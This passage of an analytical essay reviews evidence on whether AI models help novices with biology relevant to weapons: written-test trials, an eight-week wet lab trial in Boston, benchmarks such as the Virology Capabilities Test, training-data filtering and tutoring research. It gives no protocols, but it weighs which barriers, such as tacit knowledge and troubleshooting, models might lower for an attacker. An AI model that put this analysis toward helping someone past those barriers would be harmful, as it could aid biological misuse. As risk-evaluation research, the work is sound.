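The scoring helps explain why the starting point was so low. In three of the task sets, each question listed several statements, and participants had to mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. In a hypothetical question with five independent statements, raising accuracy on each statement from 55% to 70% would raise the chance of a fully correct answer from about 5% (0.55⁵) to about 17% (0.70⁵). A moderate improvement in judging individual facts can therefore more than triple the number of fully correct answers. People with models also did better at every checkpoint on a measure Zhang and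 colleagues used that gives partial credit.

Participants described in their notes how hard it was to work with scattered sources. In the control condition, one found the available material "far too complex for me to understand", another sifted through irrelevant links, and a third resorted to Reddit. But the researchers had asked them what obstacles a model might have removed, so the question partly prompted these complaints.

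Participants with several models also had to choose among the models' answers. Claude and Gemini gave one participant contradictory advice about a laboratory choice, and the participant consulted outside sources to settle it. Among people with models, 83.1% tried to verify an answer at some point, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model to trust. They were still overconfident, scoring about 45% on average when they said they were completely sure, compared with about 35% for equally sure people in the control condition.

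Four of the task sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices with models averaged 0.413 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.310 for experts and 0.104 for novices without models. Novices with models also beat experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, 0.325 to 0.253. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The results show that novices with models can outscore experts on written questions when they have much more time, not that models turn novices into experts.

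Models working alone often did better than the people who used them, as in the health study. In molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492, almost twice the score of novices using them. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, models alone scored 0.605 and novices using them scored 0.422. So the novices lost much of the benefit when they decided what to ask and which answers to accept.

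The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. People using models averaged 0.278 on it, while the best model alone scored 0.211. However, some participants had found full questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

The trial is smaller than the figure of 57 suggests, because six of the eight task sets depended on ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They alternated between working with and without models, which largely cancels out differences in ability between them, but the trial can't show whether another ten people would have gained as much. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and one of the ten mentioned past laboratory work.

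The participants also knew whether they had models, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those without models may have tried less hard because they knew they lacked the better tool, and the rules let them stop if they had made no real progress since the previous half-hourly checkpoint. Most participants in the written tasks were paid by the hour without bonuses, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to work hard for a correct answer.

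Lower effort in the control condition could have exaggerated the gain, but probably doesn't account for all of it. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task in one condition. In one of their coding tasks, the average score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them. In another, neither group scored any points.

### When everyone had the paper

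Access to models did not improve scores on Long-Form Virology, a six-part design exercise that took up to 13 hours. The control group averaged 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups did equally well on the first part, the group with models did significantly better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. This was the only task set for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper and time to study it beforehand.

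Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because it spared everyone the literature search. One control participant gave a similar reason, writing that a model would have saved time but was less necessary here than in information-heavy tasks, because this task needed little retrieval or summarising. This group's technical backgrounds can't be the whole explanation, since people from the same pool gained a great deal from models in a coding task.

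Other explanations are possible. Only 15 people did the exercise, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues also mention refusals as a limitation. When they ran four models on the exercise without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could switch to another model, but they may have lost time or received less help.

The researchers had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. That section accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the final part, so they graded people on the other seven. The mistake makes it hard to compare people with models working alone, but it probably doesn't explain the missing gain, because both groups had the same faulty instructions.

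Using the models may also have distracted participants. The models did not automatically receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves, so a participant could have had an authoritative source while the chatbot worked from a different one. One participant with models received generic suggestions until they asked a more precise question, and then checked every number against the original source. That checking would have taken time that control participants could spend on the paper. The control group's average cumulative score stayed ahead throughout, which could be due to distraction or to chance.

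A trial could separate these explanations by giving some people the paper, some a model, some both and some neither. If models helped only people without the paper, Zhang and colleagues would be right. If models helped nobody, something else about the exercise would be responsible. Without such a trial, their explanation is plausible but rests on one set of tasks, which differed from the others in several ways.

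If correct, this supports the sceptics' account of what the models contribute. Someone who already has the right paper may gain little from a chatbot, and a good reading list might replace much of its help. But it also weakens the substitution premise for people who don't have that paper. In the control condition for the other task sets, people had hours to search the whole internet and usually failed to find or recognise what they needed, so being given the right source evidently helped a lot. The exercise also involved one central paper, whereas a larger project may need many, including some that disagree.

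### Explanation or correction

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gains may come more from correcting errors than from explaining concepts or gathering information. They had a language model label participants' written notes without telling it who had used models. Notes by people with models were more likely to describe fixing a mistake that would have changed the outcome, with an estimated difference of 37.2 percentage points (confidence interval 5.6 to 66.5). They found no significant difference in how often participants did their own research or explained their own reasoning.

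Participants saw it differently. Those with access to models were asked what kind of help had been most useful. Explanations of concepts made up 35% of their answers, finding information 25%, and detecting errors only 12%. People may misjudge what helps them, and an explanation can feel more valuable than a correction that made the answer right. But there are also reasons to doubt the researchers' interpretation.

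The label for major corrections applies whenever a participant noticed and fixed a mistake, whether or not a model pointed it out. People with models also wrote longer notes, which gave them more room to mention corrections. The category that did not change covers participants' explanations of their own decisions, not the explanations models gave them. Notes by people with models scored significantly higher in a separate category for describing how a biological process works. The analysis doesn't show that the people who corrected more mistakes were the ones whose scores improved.

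The labels may also be unreliable. The results record "LLM refusal" for 22.1% of participants in the control condition, where nobody was supposed to use a language model. Either that label has an unusual meaning or the labelling model made frequent mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues simply counted the people whose notes ever described a major correction, the figures were 16.9% with models and 10.3% without. They warn against using these counts to compare the two conditions, because the counts don't adjust for who answered which questions. Still, the gap is 6.6 points in the raw counts and 37.2 in the adjusted estimate, so the finding depends heavily on the statistical adjustments.

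The Long-Form Virology result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that correction drives the gains. People make plenty of mistakes in a 13-hour exercise, even with the right paper beside them, so if models helped mainly by catching mistakes, they should have helped there too. One explanation may be that a reliable paper lets people check their own work without a model. Selection and correction would then partly overlap, because someone who has chosen a trustworthy source can check everything else against it.

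### Models trained without the dangerous texts

Some developers try to remove dangerous biology from the text that a model learns from. Whether this reduces the help a model can give depends on whether the model must already know a fact or can use a text that someone supplies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this with fairly small models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

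The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the subject, and in one form of the test they did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities. The researchers tested the models carefully because the standard multiple-choice questions were easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The filtered models performed well when they received the relevant abstract along with the question. A model can therefore use information that its developers kept out of its training, as long as someone or something finds the text for it.

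In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues come close to the repackaging claim. They write that a model probably offers limited uplift where it gets harmful information through a search tool, because people could use the tool directly. This fits the Long-Form Virology result, in which people with the paper did as well without models as with them, but it fits the rest of that trial poorly. Control participants could search the web themselves and still got only about 5% of the answers right.

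The experiment shows that filtered models can answer questions from an abstract they are given, but not that they can choose between two papers that disagree or combine findings from several. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that non-experts would find trivial once they had the abstract. Choosing and combining sources may need the background knowledge that filtering removes. A filtered model might summarise an unreliable protocol as fluently as a sound one, and be less likely than an unfiltered model to detect what was wrong with it.

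## Troubleshooting in the laboratory

People can follow a published protocol closely and still fail. Scientists usually write protocols for readers with laboratory experience, so they leave out what such readers would do anyway. They may write "mix gently" without specifying how gently, or list the steps without describing what each one looks like when it goes wrong. Equipment and supplies also vary, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may need small changes in another. When a novice gets a bad result, the cause could be the protocol, the materials or the novice's technique, and the protocol rarely helps them tell which.

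The blocker premise depends heavily on this gap. Its defenders say that people acquire tacit knowledge through practice and can't get it from a screen. But tacit knowledge includes both bodily skill, where Sandbrink expected models to have little effect, and knowledge that is merely unwritten or scattered, much of which he thought they might supply.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio has suggested that much so-called tacit knowledge is actually unwritten or scattered. If he is right, a model trained on many scientific papers, manuals and forum discussions could supply a good part of it, and the need for hands-on experience would offer less protection than it seems to.

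Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the opposing case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She draws on the history of Aum Shinrikyo and of state programmes, including the Soviet and American ones. She argues that teams hold the necessary knowledge in their daily practice, so documents alone cannot convey it. Bad management and secrecy could hold back even a well-funded programme by keeping specialists from learning from one another. If she is right, a model could answer every question correctly and still not replace a team that has worked together for years.

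Her history shows that documents and money were often not enough, but none of those programmes had a source that answers questions, so it can't show whether one would have made a difference. Secrecy may even make a model more valuable, since a group in hiding can't easily consult an outside specialist.

### Written tests of unwritten knowledge

Researchers first tested whether models have this kind of knowledge. In 2025 Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with images, about problems in ordinary virology experiments. Virologists wrote the questions to draw on practical experience and be hard to answer by searching, and other experts reviewed them. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

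Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

This is another test where one mistake loses the whole question, so the experts could have judged most statements correctly and still averaged a low score. If each question had five independent statements, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 85% correctly would score about 44%. The model did outperform the experts, but the difference in knowledge is smaller than its doubled score suggests.

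The result still counts against the substitution premise. Specialists with a web browser usually couldn't produce a fully correct answer about their own field, which suggests that the answers were not easy to find, although the experts' limited time may also explain their difficulty.

METR reports that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), so these tests can no longer show that a model is safe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a newer model, among the highest performers on the Virology Capabilities Test. It also describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

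Some written tests have been harder for models. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used unpublished multiple-choice questions prepared with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. None of the models it tested reached the experts' consensus score of 80%, though all beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's model performed about as well as human experts on a 200-question test of molecular biology troubleshooting, but worse than the other models compared.

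OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions are ones that people could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing someone in the field. Its troubleshooting questions have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol. Meta's definition of tacit knowledge refers to skills that people gain by doing the work. But the answer to a multiple-choice question can always be put into words, so these tests cover the kind of knowledge Götting has in mind and leave out physical skill.

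They also leave out the step of noticing a problem, because an expert who writes a question has already decided which details matter and included them. In a real laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it usefully, which many people in the health study failed to do even with familiar symptoms.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests that come somewhat closer to this situation. Some questions combine photographs with text written as a novice might write it, about problems such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Until shortly before mid-2025, models' answers to these questions were far worse than the advice of a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models first beat the expert scores, which ranged from 42% to 64% across three tasks.

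A model first outperformed experts on AISI's written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did so. Experts scored 44%, and the best model scored almost 90% higher, at a little over 80%. Other language models graded the answers, and AISI was still working on how to check such graders. AISI also cautions that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the support that researchers with doctorates give in a laboratory.

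### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of knowledge carries over to practical laboratory work. Their 153 participants from the Boston area were laboratory novices, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, so they were not representative of the public. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

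The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols. Participants had to work out what to do, how to use the equipment and which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The tasks were separate, used low-risk materials, and together modelled the stages of making a virus in a laboratory. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself.

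Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube. One group of 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models, according to rounded figures in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

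| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of people with models succeeding, against 55.3% of those without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about 6% of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

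Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the gap in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. They also used one-sided tests, which count only gaps in the direction they expected.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis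 after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models. The exception was the final step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps, which is consistent with this result if the summary includes only the core tasks.

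A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps were not independent. Everyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also reached the four before it, so an early lead shows up again at later steps. The comparison also depends on which step is chosen. About 13% of each group reached the milestone that the researchers had set in advance for virus production, which came fairly late in the procedure. Allowing for the way steps build on one another, Hong and colleagues put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is decent evidence of some benefit but not proof.

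### Fast answers and wrong ones

Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but cloning required analyzing particular DNA sequences and choosing matching materials, which the models often got wrong. People with models spent less time reading and sent in their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

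Cloning seems to have held down the main result considerably. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. Of the fourteen people with models who produced the virus, only four also completed cloning, compared with five of the nine in the internet group. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest how models could help with most of a project without changing the rate of complete success.

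These results also bear on the independence assumption in the earlier calculation with ten pieces of knowledge. If success at cloning and success at virus production had been independent, about 2.8% of the group with models and 2.2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual shares were roughly twice as high in the group with models and three times as high in the internet group, because the same people tended to succeed at both, as in the earlier example with stronger and weaker searchers.

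Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues think that some techniques, such as avoiding contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If so, much practical skill falls between the two kinds of tacit knowledge, because it is hard to put into words but fairly easy to film, and videos of it are already public.

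Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the drop in confidence probably wasn't just discouragement with a hard task. It seems that the internet group overrated the models because, unlike the other group, they hadn't found out where the models failed.

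Some participants may have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use varied very widely. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown a problem they couldn't describe. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. The estimate for heavier use was imprecise, consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. People who are stuck also ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit of asking.

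### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give the trial a statistical power of 90%, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But hardly anyone in either group finished, so a few lucky or unlucky people could have reversed the result.

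With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a success rate of about 12% with models. If models had almost doubled the number of people who completed the sequence, the researchers would still have found no significant difference nearly two times out of three. For an odds ratio of 3, or a success rate of about 17%, the power was 73%. Detecting the near-doubling 90% of the time would take roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as took part.

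Other people had also expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

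That was reasonable, because if models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, the effect would have been visible even in a trial this size. The result supports the moderate form of the repackaging claim for people working alone with mid-2025 models over eight weeks. It gives the strong form much less support, because the group with models was ahead on four of five tasks and at nearly every step.

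More than half of the novices in the internet group kept human cells growing to the required standard without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to manage it, because people traditionally learn this work from a mentor. Sceptics can take this as evidence for the substitution premise, since websites and videos evidently taught the novices a good deal. But it counts against the version of the blocker premise in which such skills take years of personal instruction. For this task, some of the supposedly tacit knowledge was on YouTube, and people acquired the rest through repeated attempts. The low success rates in cloning and virus production show that this doesn't hold for every task.

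The comparison also depended on a rule that neither group could ask another person for help, even online. Outside a trial, a student who gets stuck can usually ask a colleague or a stranger online. The model might have added less than it did here if the comparison had been with novices who had a helpful colleague. But someone planning a crime has good reasons not to ask around, so a baseline without human help may be more realistic for that person. The comparison doesn't cover Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's teams, because everyone worked alone.

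Participants also received things that an attacker would have to obtain, including a working laboratory and supplies. They never had to join the separate tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning work can be. But they could use the models only during their sessions and were not supposed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could spend far longer on the problem and get better at using the models. The trial can't show how these differences balance out.

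### Smaller studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

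On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. One person in the internet group failed on the first day, and the other five failures came on the second. After a second attempt, the paper reports totals of four out of five with the model and three out of five without it. The internet group's total is inconsistent with the paper's description of one success on the first attempt and one more on the second.

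The pilot's baseline was almost the reverse of the larger trial's. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them move on, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let the researchers watch people attempt more of the procedure, but it probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because people with a human adviser need a model less. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task separated the groups poorly because people without the model mostly managed it. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. Hong and colleagues used such a task, but hardly anyone with a model completed it either, so it also separated the groups poorly.

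The most useful part of the pilot is its account of how models misled people. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. It could give sound general instructions and still fail to identify the machine on the bench. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants then complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down. Volunteers had also found the video and audio version distracting and mostly went back to text, which is surprising given how popular YouTube was in the larger trial. A recorded demonstration that people can pause and replay may be easier to use than a live conversation.

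Anthropic also ran a hands-on pilot in 2025. Hong and colleagues group it with the Los Alamos study as earlier work that was very small, short or both, so it can do little to confirm or contradict their result. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Pilots of this size are better for finding problems than for estimating how much a model helps.

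AISI has reported better results for models, but in less detail. In one study, non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as people with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's report doesn't give the success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of those with models did. Graders scored the protocols from 1 to 10, and any protocol below 5 was missing at least one essential part. Researchers also checked a selection of protocols in a laboratory.

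The results differ sharply from those of the Boston trial, though the tasks and participants also differed. The models helped a great deal with written tasks, but the benefit at the bench was so small that it may have been due to chance. This is roughly what one would expect if models supply much of the unwritten knowledge but people still have to notice problems, handle materials and recover from mistakes by themselves.

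AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard wet lab tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and doesn't mention a control group. These findings alone can't show that the model was responsible, especially since so many people in Boston managed cell culture without a model. The link with heavier use could also arise because people who keep working on a problem both ask more questions and have more chances to solve it. Hong and colleagues found no clear link of this kind, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out AISI's finding.

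### Trials and newer models

No published wet lab trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. The Boston trial used models that were current in June 2025 and added two in its last weeks. Improvement seems likely in the trial's weakest area. AISI found in 2025 that models could look up DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order. Hong and colleagues mention newer tools designed for biology that make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. If general chatbots improve in the same way, more of the people who can produce the virus might also complete cloning, and the rate of complete success could rise faster than the rates for individual tasks.

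Such trials are slow. According to Righetti, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Finding people who could organise it was a greater obstacle than money. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker written tests in between, and thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

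Researchers planning the next trial would at least have a realistic idea of what novices can do with the internet alone. Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points. That would raise the success rate for the core sequence from 6.6% to about 22%, and a trial the size of the first would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the gain.

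## Tutoring compared with textbooks

If a student learns more from a textbook with a tutor than by reading it alone, and the tutor adds no new facts, the gain comes from how the material is taught. The tutor explains a step in a second way, notices a misunderstanding or answers a question when it comes up. Critics of the repackaging claim believe chatbots help in much the same way, which is roughly what the SecureBio author meant by "basically cheap domain experts".

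Education researchers have studied tutoring for decades, so their results can show whether the way information is delivered affects learning, and roughly by how much. But few studies compared a tutor with a textbook alone. Most compared tutored pupils with pupils in ordinary classes, who had a teacher as well as books. This probably understates the advantage of tutoring over a textbook, but tutored pupils also often got extra teaching time, which makes tutoring look more useful.

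### Bloom's two standard deviations

The best-known estimate of tutoring's benefit comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), in which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom compared one-to-one tutoring with conventional classes of about 30 students. He put the benefit at two standard deviations, which would lift an average student to the 98th percentile. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, borrowed the phrase "2 sigma" for a talk promoting an AI tutor.

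For his Education Next article *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas at Austin read the two doctoral dissertations that supplied nearly all of Bloom's evidence. In them, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke randomly assigned schoolchildren to whole-class teaching, tutoring or "mastery learning", which combined whole-class teaching with quizzes and feedback. The children studied probability or cartography for three weeks. The tutored children did finish about two standard deviations ahead of the whole-class group.

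Tutoring explains only part of the tutored children's advantage over the whole-class group. Tutored children who scored below 80% on a quiz in Anania's study, or 90% in Burke's, received corrections and took a new quiz, which the whole-class group never did. By Burke's account, this gave them about an hour more teaching a week. The mastery-learning group, which had the quizzes and feedback but no tutors, scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the whole-class group, leaving about 0.9 of the tutored group's advantage for tutoring. The tutors had also received special training. In a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, Kurt VanLehn, who studies computer tutors, made a related objection that Bloom had not held the required level of mastery constant.

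The tests also covered only the three-week unit, and the children had started with almost no knowledge of the subject. According to von Hippel, a 1982 meta-analysis that pooled the results of 65 studies found that tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on tests the researchers had written, but by 0.27 on standardised tests. Only one of the 65 studies found an effect of two standard deviations.

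The lower figure is usually more relevant for schools. The higher figure comes from the researchers' own tests, which matched what the tutors had taught. Nobody prepares a course to match an attacker's project, so the higher figure is not clearly a better guide for someone trying to complete one dangerous project, even though that person's aim is narrow.

### Typical effects and large programmes

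VanLehn's own 2011 review covered both human and computer tutors, and its main surprise was how little their effects differed. Human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, and computer tutors that respond to each step of a student's work raised them by 0.76, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Computer tutors that respond only to the final answer raised scores by 0.31.

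In slides about the review, VanLehn (2012) describes a common belief that tutors are more effective when they interact more often with the student. The results supported this only up to a point. Systems that also asked about the reasoning behind each step raised scores by 0.40, less than systems that only responded to the steps. All these figures compare tutoring with no tutoring, which can include studying the same material alone. They suggest that feedback during the work, which a book cannot give, is valuable, but that a long conversation may not add much more.

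These computer tutors predate chatbots, and each covered only the subjects that someone had built exercises for. Nobody was likely to build a tutor for making weapons. A language model can attempt to tutor in any subject in its training data, unless its developer prevents it.

Reviews of tutoring in schools have found smaller effects than Bloom's. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled randomised trials and found an average effect of about 0.37 standard deviations. None of the 96 studies it reviewed found a two-sigma effect like Bloom's. The later journal version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), put the average at 0.288, from 89 trials.

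Effects shrink further as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, collected 265 randomised trials of human tutoring, most of which compared tutoring with schooling as usual. The average effect was 0.42. Among American programmes assessed with standardised tests, it was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. They found that larger programmes tended to have more pupils per tutor and provide less tutoring, and that schools often ran them less well. They also suspected that expanding a programme brings in pupils who benefit less.

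The Hechinger Report describes a recent example in which researchers randomly assigned 9,000 pupils to tutoring and compared them with 11,000 others. The tutored pupils gained only one or two months of extra learning. Each minute of tutoring seemed to be about as effective as in older studies, but the pupils received too few minutes. This problem would hardly affect chatbots, which are available for as long as someone wants to use them. The other problem might affect them, because a product with hundreds of millions of users reaches many people who gain little from it.

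### How a modest gain affects rare results

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves a learner from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The same gain can more than double the number of people who reach a very high standard. Suppose a task requires a score 2 standard deviations above the original average. If everyone gains 0.37, anybody who started above 2 − 0.37 = 1.63 now meets the requirement, which raises the share of people who meet it from 2.3% to 5.2%.

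| Gain for everyone (SD) | Where a median learner ends up | Share above 2 SD | Share above 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50th percentile | 2.3% | 0.14% |
| 0.16 (large school programmes) | 56th percentile | 3.3% | 0.23% |
| 0.37 (Nickow and colleagues, 2020) | 64th percentile | 5.2% | 0.43% |
| 0.79 (VanLehn's human tutors) | 79th percentile | 11.3% | 1.4% |

If tutoring raises the average score by 0.37 standard deviations, the number of people scoring more than 3 standard deviations above the original average roughly triples, from 135 to about 427 in every 100,000. An average benefit that a sceptic could reasonably call small might therefore matter a good deal for a task that very few people can do, even if the tutor taught nothing that wasn't in the textbook.

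This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that everyone gains equally. The first assumption often works well near the average, but trials include too few people with extreme scores to test it at the extremes. The logistic curve, for example, looks much like a bell curve but has slightly more people at the extremes. With that curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations raises the share of people scoring more than 3 standard deviations above average from 0.43% to 0.84%, so the share roughly doubles instead of tripling.

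Unequal gains can change the result in either direction. If people near the top gain only 0.1 standard deviations, the share above 3 standard deviations rises from 0.14% to 0.19%. If half the people at every level gain 0.74 and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is still 0.37, but that share rises to 0.66%. The average gain alone is therefore not enough to predict how much the share will rise.

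Effects also look larger when the pupils in a study are similar to one another because, as Kraft and colleagues point out, researchers usually divide gains by the spread of scores within their own study. If the pupils in a trial vary half as much as the general population, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations in that trial is only about 0.19 of the general population's standard deviations. The share above 3 standard deviations would then be 0.24%, not 0.43%.

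All of this concerns test scores, and no researcher has shown where a biological weapons project would fall on such a scale. The table shows that average effects can understate changes among people with rare scores, but it can't be used to forecast how many more people could make a weapon.

### Language models as tutors

The most favourable well-known trial of an AI tutor took place in a Harvard physics course with 194 students (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*). One group studied surface tension at home with a tutor based on GPT-4, while the other attended a class where students worked on problems together and received feedback from an instructor. The next week, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow.

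The median score before the lessons was 2.75. It rose to 4.5 for students with the AI tutor and 3.5 for those in class, so the tutored students gained more than twice as much. Kestin and colleagues estimated the advantage at 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.73 to 1.3 after allowing for students who had reached the maximum score. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes learning in class. *Scientific Reports* published the trial in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*.

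Gregory Kestin, a Harvard physicist, gave the AI tutor the same activities and feedback notes that he planned to use in class, according to KQED. The content was therefore nearly the same in both conditions, which makes the study unusually good evidence that delivery alone can matter. But it compared the tutor with a class, not a textbook. The researchers also wrote step-by-step solutions for the model because they didn't trust GPT-4 to solve the problems correctly. Someone using an ordinary chatbot to learn something dangerous would not have an expert preparing its answers.

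A much larger trial in the summer of 2026 tested AI models as tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, through Handshake, a careers platform whose AI division ran the study. Participants completed part of a practice exam modelled on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an expert human tutor or, in the control group, educational videos on unrelated subjects. Afterwards they took a second exam without help.

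The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call AI and human tutoring equivalent if the difference was clearly smaller than 0.25 standard deviations, or 4.09 points. The AI tutors raised scores by 0.58 points less than the human tutors did, well within that margin. Equivalence also held for the mathematical questions, but the verbal results were too uncertain to establish it.

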